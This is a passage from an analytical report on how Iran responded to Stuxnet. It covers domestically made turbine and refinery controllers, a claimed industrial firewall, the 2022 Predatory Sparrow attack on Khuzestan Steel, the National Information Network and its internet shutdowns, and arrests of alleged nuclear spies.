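| General Electric | 6 |
| Siemens | 3 |
| "Frame 5", no maker given | 2 |
| Hitachi | 2 |
| Mitsubishi | 2 |
| ACEC, Dongfang, Franco Tosi, LMZ, Westinghouse, Woodward | 1 each |
| **Total** | **21** |

Frame 5 is a General Electric design, and elsewhere in the list Ahar names General Electric as the maker of one of these two turbines, so the American company's real total is probably eight. Some projects cover several machines, including the two for oil-pumping stations, which cover five each.

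Most of these brands are turbine makers. The controller on a General Electric turbine may have come from General Electric, or from a contractor who had already replaced the original. Only Woodward, an American maker of speed governors, is clearly named as the maker of the old control device. The three Siemens projects therefore don't prove that Ahar removed any Siemens controllers, let alone the models that Stuxnet attacked.

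Ten of the 21 replacements are on 25-megawatt gas turbines, which are small for a national grid, and four are on 320-megawatt steam units. Ahar doesn't describe the chips or software inside its controllers, and it gives no dates, so some of the projects may be older than Stuxnet. The list includes no nuclear sites, although a company that worked for the nuclear programme would have good reason not to advertise it.

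In six other projects, Ahar made modules for control systems by the Japanese company Yokogawa. It designed input and output modules, which connect a controller to its sensors and valves, for the South Pars gas refinery and the Nouri and Mobin petrochemical plants. It also designed communication modules for the Shazand oil refinery, and processor modules, which run the control program, for the Abadan refinery and Khorasan Steel. The Yokogawa systems evidently stayed in place, since the modules would be useless without them.

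Processor modules are worth making in Iran because a saboteur who altered one could change what the plant does. With an Iranian module, the plant doesn't have to buy spares through dealers it can't trust. But if Yokogawa's engineering software is still on the engineers' computers, an attacker can use it to load a malicious program, much as Stuxnet's makers used Step 7.

### Claims about how far Iranian systems have spread

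Iran was building turbine controls well before Stuxnet. MAPNA, the country's largest power-plant contractor, began signing licensing and technology-transfer agreements in 2001, some of which covered electrical and control systems. In 2004 it set up a subsidiary, MECO, for this work. According to its entry in the EtherCAT Technology Group's directory, *MAPNA Electric & Control, Engineering & Manufacturing (MECO)*, MECO started with 12 experts and now has more than 400 people. The group is an industry association that promotes EtherCAT, a standard that a German company developed for linking industrial machines. Licences and shared standards save a lot of work, but they also mean that foreigners know how part of the product operates.

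Larger claims appeared in February 2025. TV BRICS's *Iranian high-tech companies supply 40% of Russia's DCS technology needs* (2025) took its headline figure from Pars Today, a website of Iran's state broadcaster. Two days later, ANA's *Iran-Made Smart Control System Installed in 20 Refineries, Petrochemical Plants* (2025) reported a claim by Javad Khodatars, a marketing manager, that his company alone supplied about 40 per cent of Russia's needs. He also said that more than 20 Iranian refineries and petrochemical plants had installed the company's DCS, and that it had been in use for over ten years.

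The Russian figure is hard to believe. TV BRICS puts the revenue from Russia's oil and gas sector at about $1 million a year. If that is 40 per cent of the demand, all of Russia spends $2.5 million a year on distributed control systems, whereas Bilfinger's order for a single Iranian refinery was worth several million euros. TV BRICS also expects the revenue to rise to $6–7 million, more than twice the $2.5 million total. Perhaps the 40 per cent refers to one customer or one type of equipment.

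The domestic claim conflicts with what an official said about a year earlier. In Tasnim's *Iranian Refinery Equipped with Indigenized Control System to Go on Stream Soon*, the head of the state company that builds gas facilities promised that Iran's "first refinery" with a domestic control system would start work in the spring of 2024. Both men could be right if Khodatars was counting plants that use his product in one unit, while the official meant a refinery with an Iranian system throughout. They could also have been promoting different projects.

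If Iranian companies export their control systems, those systems lose some of the protection that comes from being rare. A foreign intelligence service that could not get a controller in Mashhad may find it easier to buy one from a customer in Russia or Pakistan.

### The firewall for Siemens systems

In May 2019 Mohammad Javad Azari-Jahromi, then communications minister, said that university scientists had built a firewall for industrial automation systems. Reuters (2019) quotes him as saying that it would neutralise sabotage like Stuxnet's in power networks, and that it had been "successfully tested".

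An ordinary firewall checks where network traffic comes from and where it is going. An industrial one can also read the commands that computers send to controllers and block any that its rules don't allow. It might let an operator's screen read a valve's position but block an instruction to replace the controller's program. Azari-Jahromi seems to have meant a device of this kind, since he said it could "recognize the given commands".

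Such a device might not have stopped Stuxnet. The worm's commands came from the laptops of authorised engineers and used normal functions of the product. A firewall that let those engineers load programs would also let the worm load them, unless the firewall compared each new program with an approved copy or blocked all changes outside planned maintenance. The firewall would also have to sit on the cable between the laptop and the controller, because an engineer who plugs in directly bypasses a device elsewhere on the network. Once the malicious code was running in a controller, a firewall could do little except perhaps detect the infected computers' regular queries.

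The minister's statements about deployment conflict. Financial Tribune's *Iran Fortifying Cyber Defenses* reports that on Thursday 16 May he said the firewall would go into use once the High Council of Cyberspace had approved it. Iran News Daily's *Indigenous firewall installed on industrial control systems* says that on Sunday he told reporters it was already on every Siemens industrial control system. Engineers can't have fitted it to every Siemens system in the country in three days. Either they had started long before the approval, or he meant far fewer systems, such as those at trial sites. Radio Farda's *Minister Claims Iran Has Developed A Cyber-Defense Shield* adds that Iran had announced plans for a test several times before. No outside laboratory is known to have examined the device.

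The announcement is better evidence about Iran's equipment than about the firewall. The developers started with Siemens and left other brands for later, which strongly suggests that Siemens systems were still common in important Iranian plants nine years after Stuxnet, even though Iran had accused the company of betrayal.

### The controllers at Natanz and Fordow

Much less is known about the enrichment plants, which mattered most. Stuxnet's code and Langner's reconstruction show which Siemens controller models Natanz used up to 2010. There appears to be no reliable public account of what Iran installed there afterwards, or of the controllers at Fordow, its second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain near Qom. Azari-Jahromi did not mention either plant when he spoke about the firewall, and his ministry did not run them.

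Commercial evidence is a poor guide here because an enrichment plant needs so few controllers. In the arrangement Langner described, a module of 18 cascades needs three of the larger Siemens controllers and 18 of the smaller ones, so ten modules would need 210, not counting spares. Iran could have smuggled in that many in a few shipments, or had a small workshop build Iranian ones, without either showing up in a company's sales figures.

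Iran had reasons both to keep the Siemens controllers at Natanz and to replace them. Engineers there knew the controllers well, and a mistake in new control software could wreck centrifuges. But Natanz was also the one place where Iran knew that a foreign government had studied its exact equipment and written code to destroy it. Some change of controllers or engineering software is therefore plausible, but this doesn't establish whether Iran changed any layers, or which ones.

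### Security, sanctions and industrial policy

Iran would have had reasons to replace foreign control systems even without Stuxnet. Sanctions cut plants off from spare parts and technical support, and the government wanted to build up domestic industry. A buyer who fears sabotage starts with the most sensitive plants and keeps avoiding foreign equipment after it becomes available again, while a buyer under sanctions replaces whatever has broken and returns to the foreign maker as soon as it can.

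Sanctions seem to have driven most of the public examples. Shahid Tondgouyan updated its Emerson system itself because Emerson would not, and the company that copied the German valve controller named sanctions as one of its main motives. The Isfahan refinery turned to Germany within months of being allowed to. Arya Sasol mentions cyber security and passive defence requirements, but only in a long list of benefits. It gives more prominence to saving about €1 million and providing work for more than 20 specialists.

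Industrial policy is just as visible. ANA's *Iran Indigenizes over 900,000 Parts of Thermal Power Plants* (2025) reports that Iranian companies made more than 922,000 power-plant parts in eight years. It lists the benefits as a steadier electricity supply, less need for foreign currency and support for local firms, and does not mention sabotage. Iran still needs foreign machinery, however. After Israeli air strikes hit two of its largest steel plants in March 2026, an energy strategist said in New Lines' *How Israeli Airstrikes Targeted Iran's Steel Industry* that Iran could not easily import replacements.

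These examples come from companies that want customers or good publicity. Engineers who replaced controllers at a secret plant because they feared sabotage would keep quiet about it, so the public record probably understates the importance of security.

A plant's reason for buying an Iranian controller doesn't change the protection it gives, but it does affect which parts the plant replaces. A plant that is short of spares replaces the modules that fail most often, while a plant that fears another Stuxnet should begin with the engineering software and the processors, even if they work perfectly.

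### The attack on Khuzestan Steel

An attack in 2022 gives some idea of whether a domestic supplier is safer. On 27 June a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have hacked three Iranian steelmakers: Khuzestan Steel, Mobarakeh Steel and Hormozgan Steel. It published what looks like security-camera footage, in which workers walk away from a machine shortly before it spills molten steel and starts a fire. *Predatory Sparrow*, a BBC article by Tidy, quotes a researcher at the security company Check Point who believes a state runs or sponsors the group. Many suspect Israel.

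Accounts of the damage contradict each other. The chief executive of Khuzestan Steel said the attack came at 5:15 a.m. and failed, and that the production line was running. In IranWire's *Hacking Group Predatory Sparrow Takes Down Steel Plants in Iran*, a source inside the company says the line was "completely closed" and would need about two more days to restart. The source thought the damage would have been worse if electricity shortages had not already idled the systems. The claim that the systems were idle is hard to reconcile with the video, since an idle steel shop should have no molten steel to spill.

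Sources also disagree about where and when the attack happened. Tidy places the fire at Mobarakeh, while most analysts, including CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, place it at Khuzestan. CCDCOE's case summary, *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, dates the attack to between midnight and 6 a.m., but SCADAfence's *The Iran Steel Industry Cyber Attack Explained* puts the loss of control at 3:08 p.m. The physical damage is fairly well supported. Tidy cites an Iranian opposition activist who points to other videos of the fire, including one that workers shot from a different angle, and to a company notice about a halt in production that the company later denied.

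No outside investigator has shown how the attackers controlled the machine. Check Point found malware that disconnected computers from the network, logged users off and locked their screens. Cimpanu (2022) notes in *Hackers hit Iranian steel industry* that it was unclear whether this malware could affect industrial equipment. The attackers also published a screenshot of a control panel belonging to Irisa, an Iranian company that supplies automation and network services to steelmakers. Certfa, a group that studies Iranian hacking, thought Irisa might have been one of the attackers' ways in.

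This is a suspicion, and no known investigation has confirmed a breach at Irisa. The attackers could have taken the screenshot from inside the steel plant without entering the supplier's network. Other entry points are also possible. Cyble's *Iran's Steel production impacted by Cyberattack* (2022) points to a second screenshot, dated the day before the attack, which shows that the plant was running an outdated version of its network-monitoring program with known flaws. An employee of Mobarakeh told IranWire that the attack on that company had come through its main server.

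All three victims were Irisa customers, but that may not mean much. Cyble's list of Irisa's customers includes most of the large Iranian steelmakers, so almost any three of them would have shared the supplier. Cimpanu also argues that a group so fond of disruption would probably have attacked Irisa's other customers if it could.

The equipment at Khuzestan was not wholly Iranian. SCADAfence, which sells industrial security products, concluded from the screenshot that the plant ran Siemens PCS 7, the product that the Idaho laboratory had tested in 2008. It thought the controllers were probably S7-400s, the family that includes the larger model at Natanz. Cyble says Irisa made the controls. Both descriptions make sense if Irisa designed the screens and programs and Siemens made the underlying equipment, an arrangement that was also common before Stuxnet. The attack is therefore weak evidence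 about the safety of Iranian controllers, but it does suggest that using an Iranian integrator is not enough to keep attackers out.

The attack also casts doubt on the firewall. If SCADAfence identified the system correctly and Azari-Jahromi's 2019 claim was true, the plant had the firewall and the attackers got past it. They might have used a computer whose traffic the firewall allowed, such as the integrator's. The simpler explanation is that the firewall was never installed on all the Siemens systems.

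A country under sanctions has few domestic suppliers, so many plants end up sharing one, as Irisa's long list of customers shows. Suppose every supplier has a 10 per cent chance of being breached in a given year. If ten plants use ten different suppliers, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one plant is exposed, but almost no chance that all ten are. If they share one supplier, the chance of any exposure falls to 10 per cent, but a breach exposes all ten. A shared supplier is also a more valuable target, so attackers will try harder to breach it and the 10 per cent is likely to rise. The state can respond by putting its best security staff into that one company, which it could not do at Siemens.

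The steel industry seems to have kept Irisa as its shared supplier. In Persian slides from February 2026, Irisa's innovation unit offered other Iranian technology companies a route through Irisa into the Mobarakeh group, which has more than 130 companies (Sadeghi, 2026, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Organisational and Industrial Automation*). Mobarakeh may have cleared Irisa of blame, or it may have had no good alternative.

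A plant that can't avoid a shared supplier can still buy its safety equipment from someone else. Overspeed protection shuts a turbine down if it spins too fast, which can limit the damage from a sabotaged controller if the protection works independently of that controller. Ahar lists 17 upgrades of such protection. In 13 of them, the site and make match those of a turbine whose controls Ahar had also replaced, so an attacker who compromised Ahar might be able to tamper with both the controls and the protection.

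## Separating Iranian networks from the global internet

The National Information Network (NIN) is supposed to help protect the whole country, whereas Iranian controllers and firewalls protect individual plants. This domestic network connects to the global internet through gateways that the state can close, and Iranian websites and services should keep working when it closes them. Officials have presented the NIN as a defence against foreign cyber attack. Iran announced the project more than four years before anyone identified Stuxnet, although some histories name the worm as one of its causes.

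### A project older than Stuxnet

ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group based in London, traces the first rumours of a national internet to 2005, the year Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president. In February 2006 a deputy communications minister presented a plan to build it within three years for about $1 billion. Five days earlier, his minister had said that nobody had allocated the money and that he didn't know where it would come from. Members of parliament doubted the plan was feasible and did not approve the first instalment. The project then made little progress, although parliament approved about $180 million for infrastructure between 2007 and 2009, according to the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran's *10 Things You Should Know About Iran’s Multi-Billion Dollar National Internet Project*.

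The government revived the plan in March 2010, three months before Stuxnet was discovered, when the communications ministry gave all public organisations six months to move their websites to servers in Iran. The main new reason since 2006 was political. After the disputed presidential election of June 2009, protesters organised on Twitter and Facebook, and the government shut down the internet. Citizen Lab's *Iran’s National Information Network* (2012), an early study by a research group at the University of Toronto, points out that the shutdown also interrupted banking and government operations. A domestic network would let the government cut Iran off from the global internet while keeping those operations running. American sanctions added another reason in 2010, when US companies stopped hosting websites with Iranian .ir addresses.

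Stuxnet probably made the project more urgent. ARTICLE 19 lists both Stuxnet and sanctions as catalysts, and *Shatter the web* (Grace, 2020) argues that the 2009 protests and Stuxnet prompted Iran to develop the network. Iran's five-year plan for 2011–2015 called for the network, and construction formally began in 2013. But Iran was already moving its websites to servers inside the country before it knew about Stuxnet, and it is hard to name any part of the network that it would not have built without Stuxnet.

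### How Iran can close its gateways and stay online

An Iranian website can keep working when Iran is cut off from the global internet only if its server, the cables that carry its traffic and the services it relies on are all in Iran. In the 2000s, even the parliament's website was on servers in the United States.

Iran planned to fix this in three phases. By March 2013 it would separate domestic from international traffic and connect every province and government organisation to the new network. By March 2014 all Iranian websites would be on Iranian servers. By March 2016 Iranians would have their own email service, search engine and operating system. *The National Information Network (National Internet)*, by the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran, attributes the delays that followed to technical problems and to infighting between hardliners and the more moderate government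 of Hassan Rouhani.

The government finally launched the first phase in August 2016. A former contractor told the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran that the result was "not even an Intranet" but a set of American-made Cisco servers that stored copies of approved content close to users. In Vestnik Kavkaza's *В Иране запустят свой собственный Starlink*, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads Iran's national cyberspace centre, still describes the network as under development. Even so, it works well enough for its main task. When Iran cut its foreign links in November 2019, government services, banks and Aparat (Iran's counterpart to YouTube) stayed online, though there was some trouble with bank transfers.

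Two organisations connect Iran to the global internet. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), a state company, carries most of the traffic, and a research institute called IPM mainly serves universities. Other Iranian providers depend on TIC for access to foreign networks, so the state can disconnect most of the country by cutting TIC's foreign links.

Iran can cut its networks off from the global internet in two ways. Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach, so Iran can withdraw its announcements, which leaves foreign networks with no path to its addresses. Or it can leave the announcements up and have the gateway discard the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that Iran has moved from mixing the two methods to relying on the second. In 2019 the announced share of Iran's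 address blocks fell from 85 to 55 per cent. In the shutdowns of 2026 it stayed above 80 per cent, so monitoring based only on announcements would have shown Iran connected as usual. The gateway can also discard some traffic and pass the rest, which lets the state keep approved users and services online.

An air gap around a single plant is much stricter than closing Iran's gateways, because it also disconnects the plant from computers elsewhere in Iran. When the gateways close, the homes, offices and servers of a country of 90 million people can remain connected to each other. A plant that relied on the NIN for protection would share a network with all of them.

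Iran can also disconnect a single organisation. In April 2012, it reportedly took the Oil Ministry and several oil facilities offline when malware attacked the ministry. This can stop an infection from spreading while engineers clean the computers, without disconnecting everyone else, but it doesn't recover data the malware has already erased.

### The official security case

The simplest official argument is that foreigners can't attack a network they can't reach. The Supreme Council of Cyberspace, the state body that sets internet policy, described the goal as "an entirely independent and well-secured network" that would exchange information with other networks only under supervision. The five-year plan went further and called for data centres that were "completely undetectable and impenetrable by foreign sources", though no engineer could guarantee that level of security.

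Officials also feared espionage. In February 2012 Jalali, the head of the Passive Defence Organization, said that Yahoo and Gmail copied every message to their control centres before delivering it. A month earlier the chief of police had called Google a "spy machine". They exaggerated, but the worry was reasonable. ARTICLE 19, which opposes the project, accepts that storing more data in Iran would reduce the risk of foreign surveillance. It also notes that the revelations of Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, encouraged other countries to store their data at home.

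Another argument was that Iran needed a network that would keep working if the country lost its outside connection, whether through a damaged cable or a decision by the United States. Grace finds it unclear how the United States could technically disconnect Iran, but American companies had already dropped Iranian websites because of sanctions, so officials had some reason to expect them to drop more.

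The government has justified closing the gateways in wartime as a defence in itself. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the government described the restrictions of June 2025, during the twelve-day war with Israel, as a way to deter Israeli cyber attacks. Aghamiri has since made a different argument for continued restrictions, defending them as a response to American and Israeli attempts to influence Iranians. He wants to block information rather than malware.

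### Which attacks a closed gateway can stop

Citizen Lab pointed out in 2012 that a national network would not have kept Stuxnet out of Natanz, because it arrived on removable storage devices. Citizen Lab also said it was unclear whether Iran's domestic network would be separate from the internet or would share equipment with it. Closed gateways do help against some other kinds of attack, though.

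| Attack | Effect of closing the gateways |
|---|---|
| Computers abroad flood an Iranian website with traffic | Stops it, unless the attacker also controls computers in Iran |
| An intruder abroad breaks into an Iranian server | Stops it, unless the server has kept its foreign connection |
| Malware sends stolen files abroad or waits for instructions | Cuts it off, unless it can use a satellite link or an approved service |
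| Malware already in place acts on its own | None |
| A contractor carries malware in on a laptop or USB stick | None |
| Someone alters equipment before delivery | None |
| An agent in Iran attacks over the domestic network | None |

Iran got the third of these benefits against Stuxnet without a national network, by blocking the worm's command servers. Blocking a few addresses is far less disruptive than closing a gateway, but it only works once somebody has found the malware and identified the servers it uses. A full closure also cuts off malware that nobody has found yet.

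However, the state has to disconnect before the attacker gets in. On 8 January 2026, Iran's traffic took more than two hours to fall almost to zero after its first sharp drop, and much malware can do its damage faster than that. On 28 February, Iran lost its connection at about 07:00 UTC, the day American and Israeli air strikes began. A country that plans to combine a cyber attack with air strikes will try to plant its malware weeks or months earlier. Closing the gateways that morning might have stopped the attackers from controlling any malware they had planted, but it would not have stopped malware already set to run by itself.

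Even during the tightest closure, some Iranian computers could be reached from abroad. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used records from 22 March to 6 April 2026 from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet for computers that respond. On at least 12 of the 14 days they examined, foreign scanners received replies from 2,484 addresses at the mobile operator MCCI, 418 at the Telecommunication Company of Iran and 186 at TIC. All of this traffic passed through the Iranian gateway. A computer that answers a scan isn't necessarily easy to break into. But the state had cut off ordinary users while leaving parts of its own telephone and gateway networks open to foreign scans, and an intelligence service would much rather break into those networks than into ordinary users' computers.

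### When Iran closed the gateways

Human-rights organisations think the network mainly serves censorship and surveillance. The dates of the shutdowns are a good test of this view, because a government that fears protesters should close the gateways at different times from one that fears hackers. Biyani's *Iran’s Internet Shutdowns are Facilitated by Careful Attempts at Fragmentation* (2022) puts Iran's connection to the outside world in November 2019 at 4 to 5 per cent of normal, slightly below Grace's figure. Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 49 days, connectivity at 2%, NetBlocks says* (2026) reports that connectivity was at 2 per cent 49 days into the blackout in spring 2026, according to NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access around the world.

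| Shutdown | Occasion | Measured connection to the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019, about a week | Protests over fuel prices | 4–5% of normal (Biyani) or 5–7% (Grace) |
| September 2022, at night for about two weeks | Protests after the death of Mahsa Amini | Mobile networks down for about 100 hours in total; fixed lines stayed up (Aceto and colleagues) |
| June 2025, one to two weeks | War with Israel | International traffic down by about 90% (Aceto and colleagues) |
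| January 2026, from the 8th | Nationwide protests | At the lowest point, 2% of the usual number of addresses answered scans (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka) |
| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | About 1% of the usual number of addresses (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka); 2% of normal connectivity on day 49 (Iran International) |

The percentages measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. Sources also disagree about when a shutdown ended. Aceto and colleagues put the January 2026 shutdown at about ten days, counting up to the first signs of recovery, while VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* puts it at 20.

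Scans are a particularly poor guide to the recovery. After both shutdowns of 2026, the number of Iranian addresses that answered Censys's scans rose to about 3.6 times its usual level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested some of these addresses and received identical 46-byte replies, even from addresses that can't belong to any computer. They concluded that a device at the Iranian gateway was sending the replies. These false replies accounted for about 89 per cent of the apparent computers.

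Three of the five shutdowns came during protests. In September 2026, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy technology minister, described a similar pattern in how Iran's restrictions had grown, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Calls Starlink A ‘Tool Of War’*. Each step he listed, from blocking the messaging service Telegram to the January blackout, followed or accompanied protests.

Known cyber attacks did not have this effect. Aceto and colleagues list the major nationwide disruptions before 2026, and none occurred in June 2022, when hackers attacked Khuzestan Steel. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because closing the gateways after an attack does little good, and the government may have taken smaller precautions that monitors could not detect.

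The January 2026 shutdown is harder to explain as defence against foreigners. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give privileged users better access. A government worried about foreign hackers would want to keep the domestic network running, since it was built mainly to work during a cut-off from the global internet. Cutting everything made sense if the government wanted to stop Iranians from talking to each other.

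The purpose of the wartime shutdowns is unclear. Iran had good reason to expect Israeli cyber attacks in both wars, but it also had reason to fear unrest and to hide the damage from air strikes. Iran International's *Iran internet blackout enters 18th day, NetBlocks says* (2026) quotes NetBlocks as saying that "chosen users" had privileged access in March while everyone else had a limited domestic network. Nobody has published the criteria for choosing those users, who could have been selected because they were politically loyal, or because their work was essential and their computers were well protected.

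### What the design and the laws suggest

The network's equipment is weak evidence of whether it was built for security or for censorship and surveillance, because the same equipment can serve both. A gateway that can block an attacker can also block a newspaper, and hosting data in Iran makes it harder for foreign spies to reach but easier for Iranian ones. Features that security doesn't require are better evidence. In 2014 Nasrollah Jahangard, a senior official on the project, said that every user should have a unique address so that the state could analyse and catalogue their behaviour, which he said would make filtering unnecessary. Unique addresses would also help investigators trace an attack inside Iran, but a competent attacker could avoid being identified this way by using someone else's computer.

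Officials told the public that the network's main purpose was to offer "pure" material, free of immorality and violence, and listed protection from cyber attack as an additional benefit. The former contractor said the project had stopped partway through because the security forces wanted to cleanse the network of religious, cultural and political impurities. The halt would also have delayed any security benefits.

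The legislation also combines the two aims. A 2021 bill would push Iranians towards domestic services, limit the bandwidth of foreign ones and give control of internet infrastructure to an agency under the armed forces and security services. Military control of the gateways could be a sensible precaution against sabotage, but slowing foreign services does little to keep hackers out. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* reports that lawmakers have received a further draft, which critics say mirrors an earlier bill that failed because it was controversial.

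The services Iran approved in early 2026 also fit censorship better than security. From 26 January, when Iran restored part of its foreign access, the authorities allowed Google, Gmail, ChatGPT, app stores and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They blocked WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown. A state that mainly feared foreign intelligence would probably have chosen differently, because attackers might plant malicious software in app stores or on GitHub, and Jalali had warned about Gmail.

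Censorship and control of protests therefore explain most, but not all, of what Iran has done with the network. Moving government websites out of the United States was an ordinary security measure, and the wartime closures may have stopped real attacks. The motive matters for a facility's security because it affects who stays connected. A government that wants to silence protesters cuts off the public but leaves its own agencies connected, even though foreign spies most want to reach those agencies.

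### What separation costs businesses and defenders

When the network launched in 2016, Vice President Eshagh Jahangiri said that it had cost 20 trillion tomans, about $6.3 billion, over three years, and that private investors had provided 80 per cent of the money.

Iran's earlier shutdowns suggest that the authorities took the economic cost seriously. In 2019, according to Biyani, they ordered individual providers to suspend service because closing the gateways would have been too costly. In 2022 they cut mobile networks at night but left fixed lines running, again to limit the economic damage. By 2026, however, they were willing to cut off almost everyone for nearly three months.

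Businesses still lacked normal internet service between the two shutdowns of 2026. After the partial reopening in January, traffic was only about a quarter of its earlier level. A pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce offered access to the foreign internet to applicants who proved their identity in person, registered fixed addresses and signed a pledge not to misuse the access.

Censorship also made firms reluctant to use the domestic network. In March 2016 Mahmoud Vaezi, then communications minister, said company executives had told him privately that they kept their servers abroad to avoid losing foreign customers if Iran filtered their sites. People in Iran can't reach websites on foreign servers when the gateways close, so each firm that kept its servers abroad left the domestic network less complete.

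Closing the gateways also makes Iranian computers harder to defend, partly because administrators can't download software updates. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix for a serious flaw on the third day of an 88-day closure. Attackers abroad can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, but administrators in Iran can't download the fix until the gateways reopen. On that day, attackers can reach every computer that still has the flaw. An approved server in Iran could distribute copies of updates during the closure, but anyone who tampered with it could infect every computer that installed its updates.

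Sanctions had made updates difficult even with the gateways open. Ali Sepehri Rad, a deputy director of the Telecommunication Company of Iran, said in 2014 that his company had to hire foreign staff through brokers to update and repair its software. Ordinary users could not buy from the official app stores, so they downloaded apps from third parties, which increased their risk of infection. Closing the gateways also cuts off outside expertise, such as the foreign research on Stuxnet that Iran's computer emergency team had relied on.

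The network also depends on the kind of equipment Iran had learned to distrust. The former contractor said that the project bought its Cisco servers from middlemen, without warranties or service contracts. In August 2016 a Tehran prosecutor ordered nine websites to shut down, but some stayed accessible because hardware malfunctioned. The malfunction was probably an ordinary fault, but without a service contract the buyers would have had difficulty getting Cisco to check.

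Centralising the gateways created a more serious weakness. When Iran reconnected to the global internet on 26 May 2026, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka were probing its address blocks from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. About 430 blocks changed state for all five cities within the same 18 hours, which indicates a single central decision. An intruder with the access used to make that change could disconnect the country, or reconnect it when it suited an attacker. The fake replies show that equipment at the gateway can also send responses that appear to come from computers all over Iran. A foreign intelligence service that controlled such equipment might be able to read or alter a great deal of traffic without entering any other network.

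Finally, closures encourage people to make their own connections. Tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, are thought to be in Iran, where owning one is punishable by up to two years in prison. The terminals bypass the gateways. If someone connects one to a computer that is also on the domestic network, an attacker abroad who controls that computer can get into the network. In June 2026 Naftali Bennett, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed that Israel had smuggled tens of thousands of terminals into Iran during his time in office to help protesters. If he was telling the truth, Iran's main adversary supplied much of the equipment for evading the closure. Hakami warned that if the trend continued, the authorities would have to cut off the electricity in the next crisis.

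## The search for spies and saboteurs among staff

Closing gateways doesn't stop someone who already works inside a plant. Iran began announcing arrests of "nuclear spies" within four months of Stuxnet's discovery, and by 2025 it was hanging nuclear staff accused of being Israeli agents. Nearly all the evidence against these people comes from the officials who accused them.

### Arrests without names

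On 2 October 2010 Iran's intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, announced that Iran had caught several nuclear spies. According to AFP's *Iran arrests 'spies' aiming to derail atomic work* (2010), he didn't say how many people had been arrested, or when. He also said that his agents had uncovered Western attacks in cyberspace and now had "complete supervision" of it. Later that month he said that the arrests had nothing to do with Stuxnet. *Iran*, an article on the British technology site The Register, treats this as backtracking, but he may not have changed his story much. In the remarks that AFP quotes, he boasts about spies and about cyberspace without saying that the spies had spread the worm. Iran is not known to have named anyone who carried Stuxnet into Natanz.

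In October 2013 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that Iran had arrested four people at a nuclear facility. Salehi, the head of the AEOI, said the authorities had watched them first and let them continue "to some extent", so as to arrest them at the right time. By waiting, investigators can learn who gives a suspect orders, but they have to be sure they can stop the suspect before any damage is done. Salehi did not identify the facility or the suspects. He also said that hostile countries were using sabotage to block a nuclear agreement, so the announcement was useful to him diplomatically whether or not the plot was real.

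Zarean, his deputy for security, described a different threat in 2014. He told the Associated Press that foreign intelligence services had approached Iranian nuclear experts on trips abroad, and that the experts had told their superiors when they got home. He didn't say how many attempts there had been or which countries were involved. If he was right, the AEOI learned of some recruitment attempts from its own staff. Employees will only report such approaches if they believe they won't be treated as spies for doing so.

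Oghab 2, or "Eagle 2", is the unit that supposedly protects Iran's nuclear programme from spies. The usual account says that Iran created it in December 2005, after catching two foreign agents at the military sites of Parchin and Lavizan, and that its head is Ahmad Vahidi of the Revolutionary Guards. No source supports these details. The general point that Iran was fighting nuclear espionage is better supported, because the New York Times reported in September 2010 that Iran had acknowledged it. If the founding date is right, Oghab 2 existed throughout the Stuxnet operation and failed to prevent it. Its size, powers and record are unknown.

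### The engineer said to have carried the attack in

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a man who may have helped Stuxnet's makers on purpose. Erik van Sabben was a Dutch engineer who worked for a company in Dubai, not for the AEOI, and often travelled to Iran. The newspaper reported that Dutch intelligence recruited him without the government's knowledge, and that he got the malware into Natanz with water pumps he installed there. He died in a motorcycle crash in Dubai on 16 January 2009, aged 36.

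Parts of this account are doubtful. Earlier press reports had described the Dutch service's recruit as an Iranian engineer, so either those reports were wrong or there were two agents. Retellings also give different dates for the sabotage, some in 2007 and others about two weeks before van Sabben's death. And a water pump can't store or run the worm, so something supplied with the pump would have had to carry it, perhaps a controller, or a USB stick holding the Step 7 project files through which the oldest known version spread.

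The timing of the worm's versions supports the story only weakly. The more aggressive versions appeared in June 2009, five months after van Sabben died, and an agent's death could explain how the attackers lost the direct route that Langner thinks they once had. But a new contractor or a change in entry rules would explain the loss equally well.

If de Volkskrant is right, Iran could have screened every AEOI employee and still missed the visiting engineer. It would have had to vet visiting engineers too, or have its own staff examine whatever they brought before it reached the control system. A programme under sanctions has few foreign engineers to choose from, which makes the second option more realistic.

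### What the killing of scientists changed

From 2010 the staff also needed protection from assassins. Attacks killed at least four scientists between 2010 and 2012, according to Reuters' *Iran Sentences ‘Israeli Spy’ To Death Over Assassinations Of Scientists*. In 2012 Iran hanged one man over the killings. It later sentenced another person to death for helping Israel find its targets, and Amnesty International reported that Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian doctor who had taught in Sweden, had been sentenced to death for espionage.

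There is little reliable public information about how Iran protected its scientists afterwards. Some senior scientists had bodyguards. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work, was travelling with guards when attackers killed him near Tehran in November 2020. Bodyguards could not protect scientists from air strikes. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iran executes man for spying for Israel in nuclear scientist case* cites local media reports that at least a dozen nuclear scientists died in the war of June 2025.

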